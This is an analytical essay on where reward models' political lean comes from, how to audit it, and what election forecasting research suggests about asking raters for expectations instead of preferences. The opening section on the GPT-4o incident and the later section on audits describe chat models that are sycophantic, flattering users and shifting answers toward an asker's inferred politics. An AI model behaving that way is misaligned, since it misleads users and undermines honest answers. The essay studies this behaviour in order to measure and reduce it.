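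In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first blamed the problem on too much focus on "short-term feedback". In a longer account on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it explained that the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It wrote that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and had probably amplified the problem.

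An added signal can change which answer earns the higher reward even if it carries less than half the weight. Suppose the main signal scores agreement 0.30 lower than correction, while user feedback scores it 0.62 higher. Agreement then earns the higher combined reward once user feedback makes up more than about a third of the total weight. These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published the real weights.

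Thumbs-up ratings come from the people who wrote the prompts, so the incident fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, but it doesn't test it because OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and fresh data. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It said memory may have made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, give a firmer account, in which the teams that investigated found they had put too much weight on conversations that users liked.

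OpenAI repeated the error when it tested the new version before release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in trials with a small share of users, people preferred the new version and were more likely to come back to it daily. Some of the company's expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' preference. When a company uses users' approval both to train a model and to test it, the test is unlikely to reveal problems caused by training on approval.

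None of these accounts mentions a partisan lean, and a thumbs-up doesn't record whether the user hoped the flattery was true or just enjoyed it.

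## Finding the source of a reward model's political lean

A reward model leans left if it tends to score left-leaning answers above otherwise similar right-leaning ones. The lean could come from raters favouring claims they hoped were true, since the reward model learned from their choices. It could also come from the text used to train the underlying language model, the prompts and answers chosen for rating, the selection of raters, or the instructions they were given. Any of these other sources could tilt the scores even if no rater ever favoured a claim because they hoped it was true.

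*BA-DPO* (2026), which adapts Direct Preference Optimization to allow for biased raters, includes a proof that explains why scores alone can't identify the source of a reward model's political lean. The proof splits each rater's bias into a part shared by all raters and a part specific to that rater. The shared part depends only on the prompt and the answer, so a model can learn it as if it were part of the answer's quality. The individual part depends on the rater's identity, which the model is never given.

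Suppose Democrats' hopes add 0.6 to the log-odds that they choose the Democratic forecast, and Republicans' hopes subtract 0.2. In an evenly split pool, the shared part is 0.2, which is roughly what the reward model learns. It would learn the same 0.2 from raters with no partisan hopes who all found the Democratic forecast slightly better written. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to change one possible source and hold the others fixed:

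| Possible source | How it could produce a left lean | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | It picked up left-leaning associations before it saw any ratings | Same ratings and training, different base models |
| Prompts and answers | The left-leaning answers happen to be better written | Same raters, with the sides swapped so that each text argues for both equally often |
| Instructions | A rule against harmful content counts against more right-leaning answers | Same raters and pairs, different instructions |
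| Who the raters are | Most raters hold left-leaning values | Same pairs and instructions, different raters |
| Raters' hopes | Most raters want the Democrat to win | Same pairs, and raters with the same expectations but different hopes |

Nobody appears to have made the last comparison with a reward model. The evidence on the others is uneven.

### A lean learned from true and false statements

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, found a political lean in reward models whose training data contained almost no politics. They first tested three public reward models trained on ordinary preference data. For the test, they used GPT-3.5 Turbo to write 13,855 pairs of statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, matched by topic and kept similar in style and length. All three models gave the left-leaning statements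 a higher average score.

The researchers then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones. They trained three sizes of Pythia, an open family of base models, on each of four datasets. The datasets covered facts from Wikipedia, school science, common misconceptions, and 4,000 very basic facts and falsehoods written by AI. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the reward model scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones, and larger models usually leaned further left.

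Fulay and colleagues checked two possible explanations for the lean. The first was political content in the training data, which made up about 2% of one dataset and less than 1% of the others. They removed what they found before training. The second was that false statements and right-leaning statements share some quirk of wording, such as more frequent negation. A simple model that used only short runs of words reproduced the lean on the AI-written facts but not on the other three datasets, and the researchers left the cause open.

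One remaining possibility is that left-leaning statements are more often accurate. That could explain part of the result for the three public reward models, which favoured left-leaning statements most on climate change and animal rights, by about 1.4 points each. On taxation, they scored right-leaning statements about 0.1 points higher. But accuracy is a poor explanation for the reward models trained on true and false statements, because they leaned left most on labour unions, which is mostly a question of values, and leaned right on the death penalty.

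The lean could also have been in Pythia already. Fulay and colleagues varied the training data and the size of the model, but all 12 combinations started from Pythia models.

### The base model

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) examined the training data of Pythia and two other open models. They used AI classifiers to label samples of documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 2.55 to 1 in Pythia's data, and by between 1.66 and 2.27 to 1 in the other three collections of pre-training text. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training data correlated strongly with the stances the models expressed (r = 0.88), and most base models already showed this pattern before any tuning. It is plausible that Pythia's training text shaped its political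 stances, but a correlation across eight issues doesn't prove it.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) isolates the effect of the base model, although it measures values other than political lean. The researchers first tested 10 leading reward models, each built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love". One developer had trained a reward model of each kind on the same preference data, and the top answers were variations of "Freedom" for the Llama-based model and "Love" for the Gemma-based one.

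Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training but stopped closing about a third of the way through. More data made the final gap smaller, and about 100,000 comparisons seemed enough to offset most of it. But reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese family, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons. Another group's reward models, trained with a method designed to preserve more of the base model, still showed a large gap after more than 630,000.

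If political values behave the same way, a company could collect perfectly balanced ratings and still get a reward model that favours one party. This is an inference, since achievement and relationships don't correspond neatly to political parties. Base models seem to represent partisanship in some form. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) identified a direction in the internal activity of a Llama chat model that separates Democratic from Republican politicians' tweets, then compared the chat model with its base version along that direction. It concluded that alignment training leaves this partisan structure intact. A reward model must be able to recognise which side a text is on before it can learn to prefer that side, though recognising a side doesn't imply preferring it.

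Comparing one model's political test scores before and after preference training is not a safe way to measure the effect of the ratings. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that after fine-tuning on ordinary language tasks, including summarisation and question answering, models' average scores on a popular political quiz differed significantly from those of the base models. Some of the change after preference training may therefore be a side effect of training in general.

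### Prompts, answers and instructions

Preference datasets can be even more lopsided than pre-training text. Ceron and colleagues classified 4,205 documents in one such dataset as left-leaning and 941 as right-leaning, a ratio of about 4.5 to 1, although the two groups together made up only 2.3% of the data. These counts don't measure how often left-leaning answers beat right-leaning ones. A reward model would learn no lean from a dataset full of left-leaning answers if they lost as often as they won. But it could still get much more training in telling good left-leaning answers from bad ones than in doing the same for right-leaning answers.

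A reward model can also learn a lean indirectly. If raters prefer answers with a measured tone, and the left-leaning answers in the data are more often measured, the reward model may learn to reward left-leaning content itself. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) offers a way to test for this. It alters one answer in each pair to add a particular feature, then compares how strongly that feature predicts human choices and the reward model's choices. If the feature predicts the reward model's choices more strongly, training has exaggerated a pattern in the data. The features in that paper weren't political, but an auditor could alter an answer's political side in the same way.

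Instructions are harder to study from outside, because companies rarely publish them in full. A rule against "harmful" answers could produce a lean if raters apply it more readily to blunt statements about immigration than to blunt statements about the rich. A company could test this directly by randomly splitting a pool of raters in half, giving each half a different version of the instructions, and training a reward model on each half's ratings. *From Constitutions to Control* sets up a version of this test with AI judges. It varies the weights on its written criteria, uses them to select training answers, and measures the political lean of the result with 2,000 questions on 25 topics. AI judges follow instructions differently from people, so a company would still have to repeat the test with its own raters.

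### Who the raters are

One way to try to work out who rated the answers is to find whose opinions the reward model shares. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) compared seven public reward models with the survey answers of 60 groups of Americans. How closely a reward model matched the public depended mostly on the model, but all seven ranked the groups in a similar order, with an average correlation of 0.67 across all groups and 0.83 across political parties. They most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education.

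The reward models' closeness to the opinions of Southerners without degrees does not show that this group did the rating. The seven reward models may be similar to one another because they share sources, and three came from the same project, OpenAssistant. The measure may also favour some groups. Elle turned each reward model's scores into percentages and compared these with the percentages of each group that chose each answer. A reward model that scored all the options about equally would look closest to whichever group was most evenly divided, whatever that group believed. This might help explain why people with more extreme ideologies tended to rank low.

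Two of the seven, UltraRM and an OpenAssistant model, also appear in Fulay and colleagues' study, where they leaned left. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because plenty of Southerners hold left-leaning views on some issues, but they give very different impressions of the same reward models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, found similar problems with measures of social bias. Leading reward models avoided stereotypes about race and religion but favoured stereotypes about gender and professions, so two opposite biases could cancel out and give an overall score near zero. Results also depended on how the task was worded. Rephrasing the prompt raised one reward model's accuracy on a set of moral comparisons from 42% to 69%.

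To find out whether raters' politics matter, researchers have to train models on ratings from different groups of people. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, using ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI answers for toxicity, helpfulness, sensitivity, stereotyping and emotional awareness. The answers came from a shared pool of 1,761, and all the prompts concerned gender. After adjusting for age, gender, ethnicity and country, the researchers found that conservatives gave higher ratings than liberals for sensitivity and emotional awareness, but the two groups' ratings for toxicity, helpfulness and stereotyping did not differ significantly.

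The paper's abstract says that conservatives rated answers 27.9% higher on emotional awareness, but the full regression results list 27.9% for sensitivity and 27.1% for emotional awareness. Both figures come from odds ratios (1.279 and 1.271), so they describe higher odds of a better rating, not ratings that were a quarter higher. If a liberal had a 50% chance of rating an answer above some point on the scale, a comparable conservative would have a 56% chance.

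Ali and colleagues then trained separate versions of seven language models on liberals' and conservatives' ratings, using equal numbers of each. The versions trained on liberals' ratings of emotional awareness scored 0.049 higher for that quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, than those trained on conservatives' ratings (p = 0.010), and were no more or less toxic. Since the prompts and the amount of data were comparable, this is fairly good evidence that raters' politics can affect a trained model. The researchers used Direct Preference Optimization, which doesn't train a separate reward model, so the result isn't direct evidence about reward models.

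The reason for the difference is less clear. GPT-4o-mini did the scoring, and its standard for emotional awareness may be closer to that of liberals. Conservatives also agreed with one another slightly less, at least about toxicity, and a model learns less from noisier ratings. Desirability bias seems an unlikely explanation, because these answers gave raters few outcomes to hope for. Some of the answers came from a model told to answer as a Republican voter, so the researchers could have checked whether conservatives rated those more generously. Their regression has no term for this, and such a preference would probably reflect values rather than desirability bias.

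Two other designs vary who gives the feedback. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) builds artificial feedback from Democrats' and Republicans' answers to the 500 survey questions on which the parties differ most. This keeps the questions fixed, but it assumes that people would reward a chatbot for matching their survey answers, which is part of what an auditor wants to find out. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses real ratings from PRISM and compares training on all raters with training on more representative groups of them. Because PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, changing the raters also changes the prompts, so a difference between the trained models could come from either.

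### A lean, or agreement with the user?

A chatbot that looks left-leaning may be guessing what the person asking wants to hear. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested this by putting the same questions to six chat models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and changing only how the asker described themselves. Their main comparison used 500 survey questions that divide Democrats from Republicans:

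| Asker | Questions on which the model's answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| No description | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Describing the asker as a university researcher who audits AI made almost no difference. When the models had no description of the asker and had to say which answer that person wanted to hear, they picked the Democratic one 75% of the time. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a standard audit partly measures how much a model accommodates an asker it assumes is left-leaning.

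One piece of the researchers' evidence for accommodation is weaker than it looks. The models that leaned furthest left with no description also moved furthest right for a Republican (r = 0.80). But how far a model moved is calculated partly from its starting lean, which by itself pushes the correlation upward, and there were only six models. The main result doesn't depend on this correlation, though it is compatible with some fixed lean. Averaging the two partisan conditions would put each model between 50% and 68%, which is lower than its default score but may still be above the midpoint.

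These were chat models, but the same method would work on a reward model. Let d be the score of a left-leaning answer minus the score of its right-leaning counterpart. The auditor measures d once when the prompt identifies the user as a Democrat and once when it identifies the user as a Republican. Then

fixed lean = (d_Democrat + d_Republican) / 2

accommodation = (d_Democrat − d_Republican) / 2

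If d is 0.8 for Democrats and −0.4 for Republicans, the fixed lean is 0.2 and the accommodation is 0.6. An auditor who used only a prompt without a description might find a gap of 0.6 and mistake most of it for a fixed lean. The calculation assumes that the two descriptions are equally strong, so the auditor should pair "progressive Democrat" with "conservative Republican".

### Does alignment make forecasts more hopeful?

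People of all parties hope to recover from illness and keep their jobs. If raters reward answers that make such outcomes sound likely, their biases won't cancel out in a politically balanced pool, because both sides share them. *BA-DPO* proves that a model can absorb this kind of shared bias, which here would make the model too hopeful without making it partisan.

Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, seem at first to have measured this. They gave 16 chat models 60 everyday, business, health and policy scenarios, such as a student taking an exam. They asked for the probability of success and, separately, the probability of failure, then calculated

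skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive skew, described as optimistic. In a comparison of 11 base models with their chat versions, alignment lowered the skew in all five Qwen pairs, by 6 to 16 points, and raised it in all four Llama pairs, by 15 to 41 points.

This formula just adds the two probabilities and subtracts 100, so it doesn't reliably measure optimism. A model that gives success an unjustified 80% chance and failure 20% has a skew of zero. One that gives them 60% and 55% has a skew of +15 and counts as optimistic, although it has also overstated the chance of failure. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge this problem with GPT-5.4-mini, whose positive skew they describe as "joint inflation, not directional optimism". The benchmark mostly shows that many models give inflated probabilities for whichever outcome the question mentions. It also shows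 that alignment can change this tendency in opposite directions in different model families, which is a good reason not to generalise from one model.

The scenarios have no known outcomes, so the results can't show whether any forecast was too optimistic. The comparison between base and chat versions covers every stage of alignment, so it can't isolate the effect of raters' hopes. A better test would use several hundred possible events that nearly everyone wanted to happen and whose outcomes are now known. An auditor could pair a forecast that each event would happen with an equally well-argued forecast that it wouldn't, then check whether the reward model preferred the hopeful forecast more often than the events occurred.

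### An order for the tests

Some of these tests need only the finished reward model, while others require retraining or new ratings. Starting with the cheapest gives this order:

1. Measure the lean separately for each topic, using mirrored pairs and at least two prompt formats. If the lean changes direction with the format, the measurement needs fixing before anything else.

2. Score the same pairs for a Democratic user, a Republican user and a user who mentions no party. If the fixed lean is close to zero, the problem is agreement with users, and the place to look is ratings from people who wrote their own prompts.

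3. Retrain on the same ratings from a second base model, several times each with different random seeds. If the lean differs between base models by more than it varies between seeds, the base model is responsible for the difference.

4. Remove the political comparisons from the data and retrain. Raters' judgments of political answers can't be the source of a lean that remains.

5. Collect new ratings from the same raters, with the sides swapped. If the lean disappears, it probably came from differences between the original answers.

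6. Give random halves of the pool different instructions and train a reward model on each half's ratings.

7. Have Democrats and Republicans rate the same pairs, then train a reward model on an equal number of ratings from each party. If both reward models lean the same way by the same amount, the mix of parties in the pool isn't the cause. If they differ, the reason could be values, expectations or hopes.

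8. Estimate how much hope contributes. The mirrored-pair audit gives b, the effect of hope on the log-odds of a choice. Multiplying b by the pool's average hope gives the approximate lean that hope would produce. If 70% of raters want the Democrat to win and 30% want the Republican to, the average is 0.4, and a b of 0.2 would produce a lean of 0.08. If the reward model scores Democratic forecasts 0.5 higher, hope explains only about a sixth of the gap. To check this, the company can retrain with each rater's hope as an extra term in the formula for their choices, then leave that term out when scoring answers. The lean should fall by about 0.08.

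## What election forecasting learned by asking voters who will win

If raters' hopes explain part of a reward model's partisan lean, a company could ask raters what they expect instead of what they prefer. Election researchers have compared these two kinds of question for decades, though with voters rather than people who rate AI answers.

Pollsters usually ask the intention question, "Whom will you vote for?", while citizen forecasting uses the expectation question, "Who will win?" Since 1952, the American National Election Studies, an academic survey, has asked the same people both questions before presidential elections, typically a month ahead. In 1984, 60% of respondents intended to vote for Ronald Reagan and 88% expected him to win, so at least seven in ten of those who intended to vote for his opponent, Walter Mondale, must have expected Mondale to lose.

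The simplest forecast is whichever candidate most people expect to win. Predicting a vote share takes another step, since Reagan was never going to get 88% of the vote (he got 59%). PollyVote's *US 2024 -> Expectations*, a page from a project that combines election forecasts, gives this conversion:

V = 41.4 + 15.9 × E

V is the percentage of the two-party vote that goes to the party holding the presidency, and E is the share of respondents, from 0 to 1, who expect that party to win. If 70% expect it to win, the forecast is 52.5%. The forecast reaches 50% only when E reaches 0.54, so if only a bare majority expects the party to win, the forecast is a narrow defeat.

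### Where the two questions disagree

The best-known comparison is by Rothschild and Wolfers (2012), in *Forecasting Elections*, who used the same survey to study 345 state races in ten presidential elections between 1952 and 2008. The candidate most people expected to carry the state did so in 81% of races, and the candidate most people intended to vote for did so in 69%. Usually the two questions pointed to the same candidate. In the 77 races where they disagreed, expectations were right 60 times and intentions 17. (Another passage of the paper counts 76 races and puts expectations at 76% instead of 78%, which hardly matters.)

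The polls averaged only 38 respondents per state. In a sample that small, chance can easily put the losing candidate ahead. Even when interviewers asked people after the election how they had voted, the majority answer matched the state's winner in only 70% of races. The intention question therefore did badly mainly because the samples were so small, not because people changed their minds.

Asking voters who will win has a smaller advantage over asking how they will vote when polls are larger. Rothschild and Wolfers gathered every poll they could find, from any country, that asked both questions, most with about 1,000 respondents. In the last 90 days before an election, expectations correctly predicted the winner in 83% of polls and voting intentions in 76%. Much of that difference comes from 36 Australian polls covering only three elections, and without them the figures are 83% and 80%.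 More than 180 days ahead, expectations did worse than intentions, at 48% against 63%, but this result also depends on Australian polls. Without the 86 early Australian polls, which covered two elections, the figures are 65% for expectations and 61% for intentions.

### What each voter knows about other voters

Rothschild and Wolfers explain the advantage with a simple model. Each voter carries out an informal poll of m people, made up of the voter and m − 1 friends, relatives and colleagues. If a share v of the whole electorate supports the Democrat, the share in a random group of m people will vary around v, with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√m) in a close race. The voter expects the Democrat to win if more than half the group supports the Democrat. The probability of this is

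P(expects the Democrat to win) = Φ(2√m · (v − 0.5))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the group, the more sharply expectations should change as v passes 50%.

Researchers can therefore estimate m without asking voters about their friends. Across the state races, expectations varied with the result as if each voter had seen the true vote share with an error of 15 percentage points. Setting 1/(2√m) equal to 0.15 gives an m of about 11, so each voter's expectation draws on as much information as a random poll of about 11 people. The pollster gets only part of this information, because the voter names a winner and not a vote share.

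Friends tend to vote alike, so a social circle has to include more than 11 people to be as informative as 11 strangers. Rothschild and Wolfers used a survey from 2000 that asked people how their friends had voted. They found that slightly less than half of the variation in votes was common to a social circle, and concluded that each voter draws on about 20 people. That figure is doubtful because, by the design-effect formula that applies to repeated judgments from one rater, 20 people whose votes are that strongly correlated provide about as much information as two independent voters. Voters could match the information from 11 strangers only by allowing for their friends' politics or by knowing other things about the race. The estimate of 11 is safer because it is based on how accurate voters' expectations were.

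The model also separates what voters know individually from what they all learn from the same news. Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that this common information accounts for only about 14% of the variation in expectations. People in the same state disagreed a great deal about who would win, especially in close races, whereas nearly all of them would have expected the same winner if they had relied on the same television report. This matters for the method because a thousand people who all repeat one poll add no information to it.

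### Britain, other methods and 2024

Britain is a harder test, with more parties and an uneven relationship between votes and seats. In *Vote Expectations Versus Vote Intentions*, Murr, Stegmaier and Lewis-Beck collected polling data from 449 months between 1950 and 2017 in which pollsters had asked people both how they would vote and who they thought would win. They fitted a formula to the earlier elections, used it to forecast 1987, then added 1987 to the data and repeated the process for each election up to 2017. In the most closely matched comparison, the formula predicts a party's share of seats from its previous share and either expectations or intentions, so only the question differs.

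Over 230 months, forecasts based on voters' expectations were right about the winning party 80% of the time, and forecasts based on voting intentions 73%. The average error in seat share was 3.9 points for expectations and 4.9 for intentions. But these months cover only eight elections, and two of them heavily influence the comparison of winners. Before the Conservative victory of 2015, expectations were right in every month and intentions in 37% of months. Before Labour's landslide of 1997, expectations were right in only 15% of months and intentions in 62%. The Conservatives had won the previous four elections, so voters may have been slow to believe that the party could lose.

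The forecaster Andreas Graefe made a wider comparison in 2014 that covered the last 100 days before each of the seven US presidential elections from 1988 to 2012. According to PollyVote, voters' expectations predicted vote shares with 51% less error than polls of voting intentions and 6% less than prediction markets, where people bet on the result. Expectations also beat statistical models and expert judgment, although Murr and colleagues say the same study found that expectations and the models tied at picking winners. The advantage over polls is large, but a 6% advantage over markets in seven elections could easily be luck.

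The method failed in 2024. Leiter and Lewis-Beck (2024), in *Citizen Forecasting for the 2024 Presidential Race*, reported that in April more Americans expected Donald Trump to win than expected Joe Biden to. After Kamala Harris replaced Biden, expectations swung to the Democrats. In the last survey, which ended on October 2, 55% expected Harris to win and 42% expected Trump to, and the researchers forecast a Harris victory. Jackson (2024), in *A series of polls asked voters not who they will vote for*, quotes their claim that in every election since 1956 in which more than half of respondents expected one candidate to win, that candidate won. Rothschild and Wolfers's figures don't support this. Among respondents who named a major-party candidate, majorities wrongly expected Richard Nixon to win in 1960, Jimmy Carter in 1980 and Al Gore in 2000.

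The miss was smaller than it looks. A lead of 55 to 42 makes E about 0.57, which PollyVote's formula converts to 50.4% of the two-party vote for Harris. She received 49.2%, according to East Carolina University's *Dr. Lockerbie's 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*. The formula's prediction was close to a tie and off by just over one point, so it was a mistake to treat a 13-point lead in expectations as decisive.

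Other methods also leaned too far toward Harris. In *The PollyVote Forecast for the 2024 US Presidential Election*, Graefe (2024) combined polls, expectations, models and naive forecasts to predict 50.8% for her, but warned that the polls might be overestimating her lead. In *The 2024 US Presidential Election Forecasts*, Mongrain and Stegmaier conclude that intention polls underestimated Trump, while state-by-state models did quite well. If voters based their expectations partly on those polls, they would have shared the polls' error, and asking more voters would not have removed it.

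Forecasters still ask voters who will win. Graefe (2025), in *Combining Forecasts for the 2025 German Federal Election*, included expectations in a combined forecast. *Who will win the election?* (2026) introduced the method to South Korea's local elections and found that expectations in Seoul and Gyeonggi favoured the Democratic Party more than voting intentions did. Both papers appeared before the elections they covered, so they don't yet add evidence about the method's accuracy.

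### Voters expect the winner they hope for

Borrowing this method to reduce wishful ratings is difficult because researchers first documented wishful thinking in elections through expectation questions. The 1932 figures for Roosevelt's and Hoover's supporters came from one such question. In 1983 the psychologists Donald Granberg and Edward Brent found a strong link between the candidate people preferred and the one they expected to win in the presidential elections from 1952 to 1980. The link is just as clear in Rothschild and Wolfers's state races. Among people who intended to vote Democratic, 69% expected the Democrat to carry their state, compared with 27% of those who intended to vote Republican, a gap of 42 points. The correlation between intentions and expectations was 0.42.

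Some voters show this bias much more than others. In *More than wishful thinking*, Meffert, Huber and colleagues (2011) analysed telephone surveys of 1,501 Austrians before the 2006 election and 3,583 Germans before the 2005 election. Respondents rated how much they liked each party and judged, for example, how likely a small party was to win enough votes to enter parliament or a coalition was to get a majority. Among people with little education and political knowledge, liking a party or coalition raised their expectations of its success by 30 to more than 40 percentage points. Among the best informed, the effect was smaller in Germany and disappeared in Austria.

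In both countries, people who identified with a party overrated the parties they liked, but their judgments across all the questions were slightly more accurate than those of people who didn't identify with one. However, Meffert and colleagues counted a judgment as accurate if it matched the published polls, and the polls were wrong about both elections. In Germany, the Christian Democrats finished about five points below their last polls. Some respondents counted as inaccurate may have been better forecasters than the pollsters.

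Most of this research uses surveys from the weeks before an election, so some people's forecasts are out of date by polling day. Stiers and Dassonneville (2018), in *Affect versus cognition*, avoided this problem by questioning Belgian voters in an exit poll. They examined how far education and attachment to a party explained people's tendency to overestimate the result of the party they had just voted for.

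This evidence doesn't prove that hope causes the expectation. Rothschild and Wolfers offer an explanation that doesn't require wishful thinking, which is that a voter's own vote is evidence about the electorate. If you poll yourself and ten friends, your own vote can tip the count, so you should expect your candidate to win more often than the other candidate's supporters do. In an evenly balanced race, their simple model predicts that 63% of voters will expect their own candidate to win. A fuller version, which allows for friends being similar to each other and for shared news, predicts 58%.

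The actual figure across all the state races was 71%. Rothschild and Wolfers estimate that their model explains about half of the partisan gap. Their numbers for a close race suggest a wider range, with the model explaining about 15 of the gap's 42 points in its fuller version and 25 in its simple one. The rest could come from wishful thinking or from voters forgetting that their friends are unusually like them. These two explanations are hard to separate with surveys, but easier to separate with experiments that randomly assign which outcome people hope for.

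### When opposite errors cancel

If expectations are this partisan, the accuracy of the average needs explaining. Suppose a Democrat is going to get 49% of the vote and lose. Voters on each side predict the Democrat's share, and their hopes pull them in opposite directions. With invented figures, the average forecast depends on who is in the sample and what else they get wrong:

| Sample and errors | Democrats predict | Republicans predict | Average |
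|---|---|---|---|
| Half Democrats, equal and opposite errors | 53% | 45% | 49.0% |
| 70% Democrats, equal and opposite errors | 53% | 45% | 50.6% |
| Half Democrats, stronger wishful thinking among Democrats | 55% | 47% | 51.0% |
| Half Democrats, equal wishful thinking, and everyone trusts a poll that is 3 points too high | 56% | 48% | 52.0% |

Only the first average gives the right winner, and a larger sample wouldn't correct the other three. A pollster who knows how many Democrats are in the sample can correct the second by reweighting the 70% group to half. Reweighting can't correct the last two, because their groups are already the right size.

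Real errors rarely balance perfectly. Rothschild and Wolfers estimated what share of an unbiased sample in each state would have expected a Democratic win, given the result. The actual share was 20 percentage points higher than this among people who intended to vote Democratic and 11 points lower among those who intended to vote Republican. In the full sample, most of the error cancelled, leaving a bias of about 4 points in the Democrats' favour.

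Rothschild and Wolfers then tried forecasting from one party's supporters alone, which left about 19 people per state. After they subtracted the average bias for that party, the Democrats' expectations predicted vote shares with a root mean squared error of 7.0 points, against 7.5 for the whole sample's voting intentions. For Republicans the figures were 6.2 and 7.1. A one-sided pool can therefore produce a useful forecast, but only if the forecaster knows how large its bias usually is, which Rothschild and Wolfers learned from more than 300 past results.

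Wishful thinking can even improve a forecast. Riordan and Ganser, in *Wishful Thinking Can Improve Citizen Forecasting*, surveyed 1,000 eligible German voters four weeks before the 2013 federal election and asked them to divide 100 points among seven parties and "others". People expected higher shares for the party they supported. This improved the forecast because everyone else underestimated those parties, and the supporters' optimism made up part of the shortfall.

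The supporters were better forecasters because everyone else underestimated the parties, and the supporters' optimism happened to push their predictions in the right direction. Had everyone else overestimated the parties, the same optimism would have made the forecast worse. Riordan and Ganser checked whether the supporters did better because they were more involved in politics, and found that this was not the reason. They also ask whether the result was a coincidence, since it comes from a single election and the survey's predictions were poor overall.

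### Three conditions

Citizen forecasting works best when voters have private information about other people. A Republican may know that her Republican neighbours all plan to stay at home, but her answer to the intention question would not reveal it. Murr and colleagues cite a German survey in which the size and political mix of people's social networks, and how often they talked about politics, were among the most important predictors of their forecasts. Expectations lose this advantage if people take them from published polls. Raters' expectations would also lack it if raters had no idea how anyone else would judge an AI answer.

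Errors also have to fall on both sides of the actual result, and selecting the best forecasters doesn't guarantee this. *Working the Crowd* analyzed 279,003 survey responses from six Canadian national and provincial campaigns between 2011 and 2022. More educated and more interested people were more likely to forecast correctly, but relying on them alone didn't necessarily improve the combined forecast. This may be because well-informed people follow the same news and make the same mistakes, while a more varied group's mistakes offset one another.

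Finally, converting voters' expectations into a forecast of vote share requires election results to check against, as well as survey answers. Under Rothschild and Wolfers's first conversion, if 70% of the voters in a state expect a candidate to carry it, the candidate should get about 58% of the vote. PollyVote's formula converts the same 70% to 52.5% when the question is about the whole country and the candidate's party holds the presidency. Rothschild and Wolfers fitted their conversion to 311 state results, and Graefe based the original version of PollyVote's on 217 surveys conducted between 1932 and 2012. Even with that record, forecasters in 2024 read too much into a 55% majority.

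## Rewriting the rating question to ask for an expectation

A Republican rater may hope his candidate will win but expect the Democrat to. If a rating screen asks him which forecast is better, he may choose the one that favors the Republican because he likes its conclusion. An expectation question lets him report what he thinks will happen, or what he thinks other people would choose, without endorsing it. The company has to decide which of these two expectations it wants before it writes the question.

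### Three wordings

A company could replace "Which answer is better?" with any of these:

1. *Accuracy question:* "Once the result is known, which answer will prove more accurate?"
2. *Panel question:* "Imagine that 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans compared these answers. Which answer would more of them rate higher?"
3. *Share question:* "Out of 100 Democrats, how many would choose answer A? Out of 100 Republicans, how many would choose it?"

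The accuracy question suits forecasts because we will eventually learn which answer was right. It measures what the rater believes, so our Republican, who expects the Democrat to win, would pick the Democratic forecast. But most people expect their preferred candidate to win, so the new wording may change very little for them. If expectations in a pool of 70% Democrats and 30% Republicans were as partisan as those of the voters in Rothschild and Wolfers's state races, raters would choose the Democratic forecast 56% of the time, the same share as in the earlier example with the own-choice question.

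The panel question is for disputed facts, such as whether a gun law reduced homicides, when the company has no agreed answer and can't find experts whom both sides accept. It measures what raters think would persuade a politically mixed group, which is at best a rough guide to the truth. The company should also say what the panel is rating. Predicting which answer a panel would "rate higher for its use of evidence" is different from predicting which it would "rate higher", and Coyne points to a large literature showing that very small changes in wording can substantially change people's answers.

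For value questions, such as whether a state should require a licence to buy a handgun, the share question fits best. A rater can report that 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans would choose answer A without having to pick a winner, so the disagreement stays in the data. The question leaves out independents, though, so a company that wants ratings to represent the public would have to ask about them too.

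Raters can also present a preference as a prediction. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that people sometimes override their own judgment when they believe their answers will shape a learning system. A rater who wants the chatbot to favour Democrats can say that the panel would prefer the Democratic answer, and nobody can tell from one reply whether he believes it.

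### From replies to training labels

The reward model needs a label for each pair of answers. A *hard label* is 1 if answer A won and 0 if it lost. A *soft label*, μ, can be any number in between, such as 0.5 for a tie. Both work with the same loss:

loss = −[μ · ln σ(d) + (1 − μ) · ln(1 − σ(d))]

Here d is the score of answer A minus the score of answer B. With a hard label, one of the two terms disappears and the formula becomes the usual loss for a recorded choice. With a soft label, the loss is lowest when σ(d) equals μ, so training on a label of 0.52 moves the score gap toward ln(0.52 / 0.48), or about 0.08.

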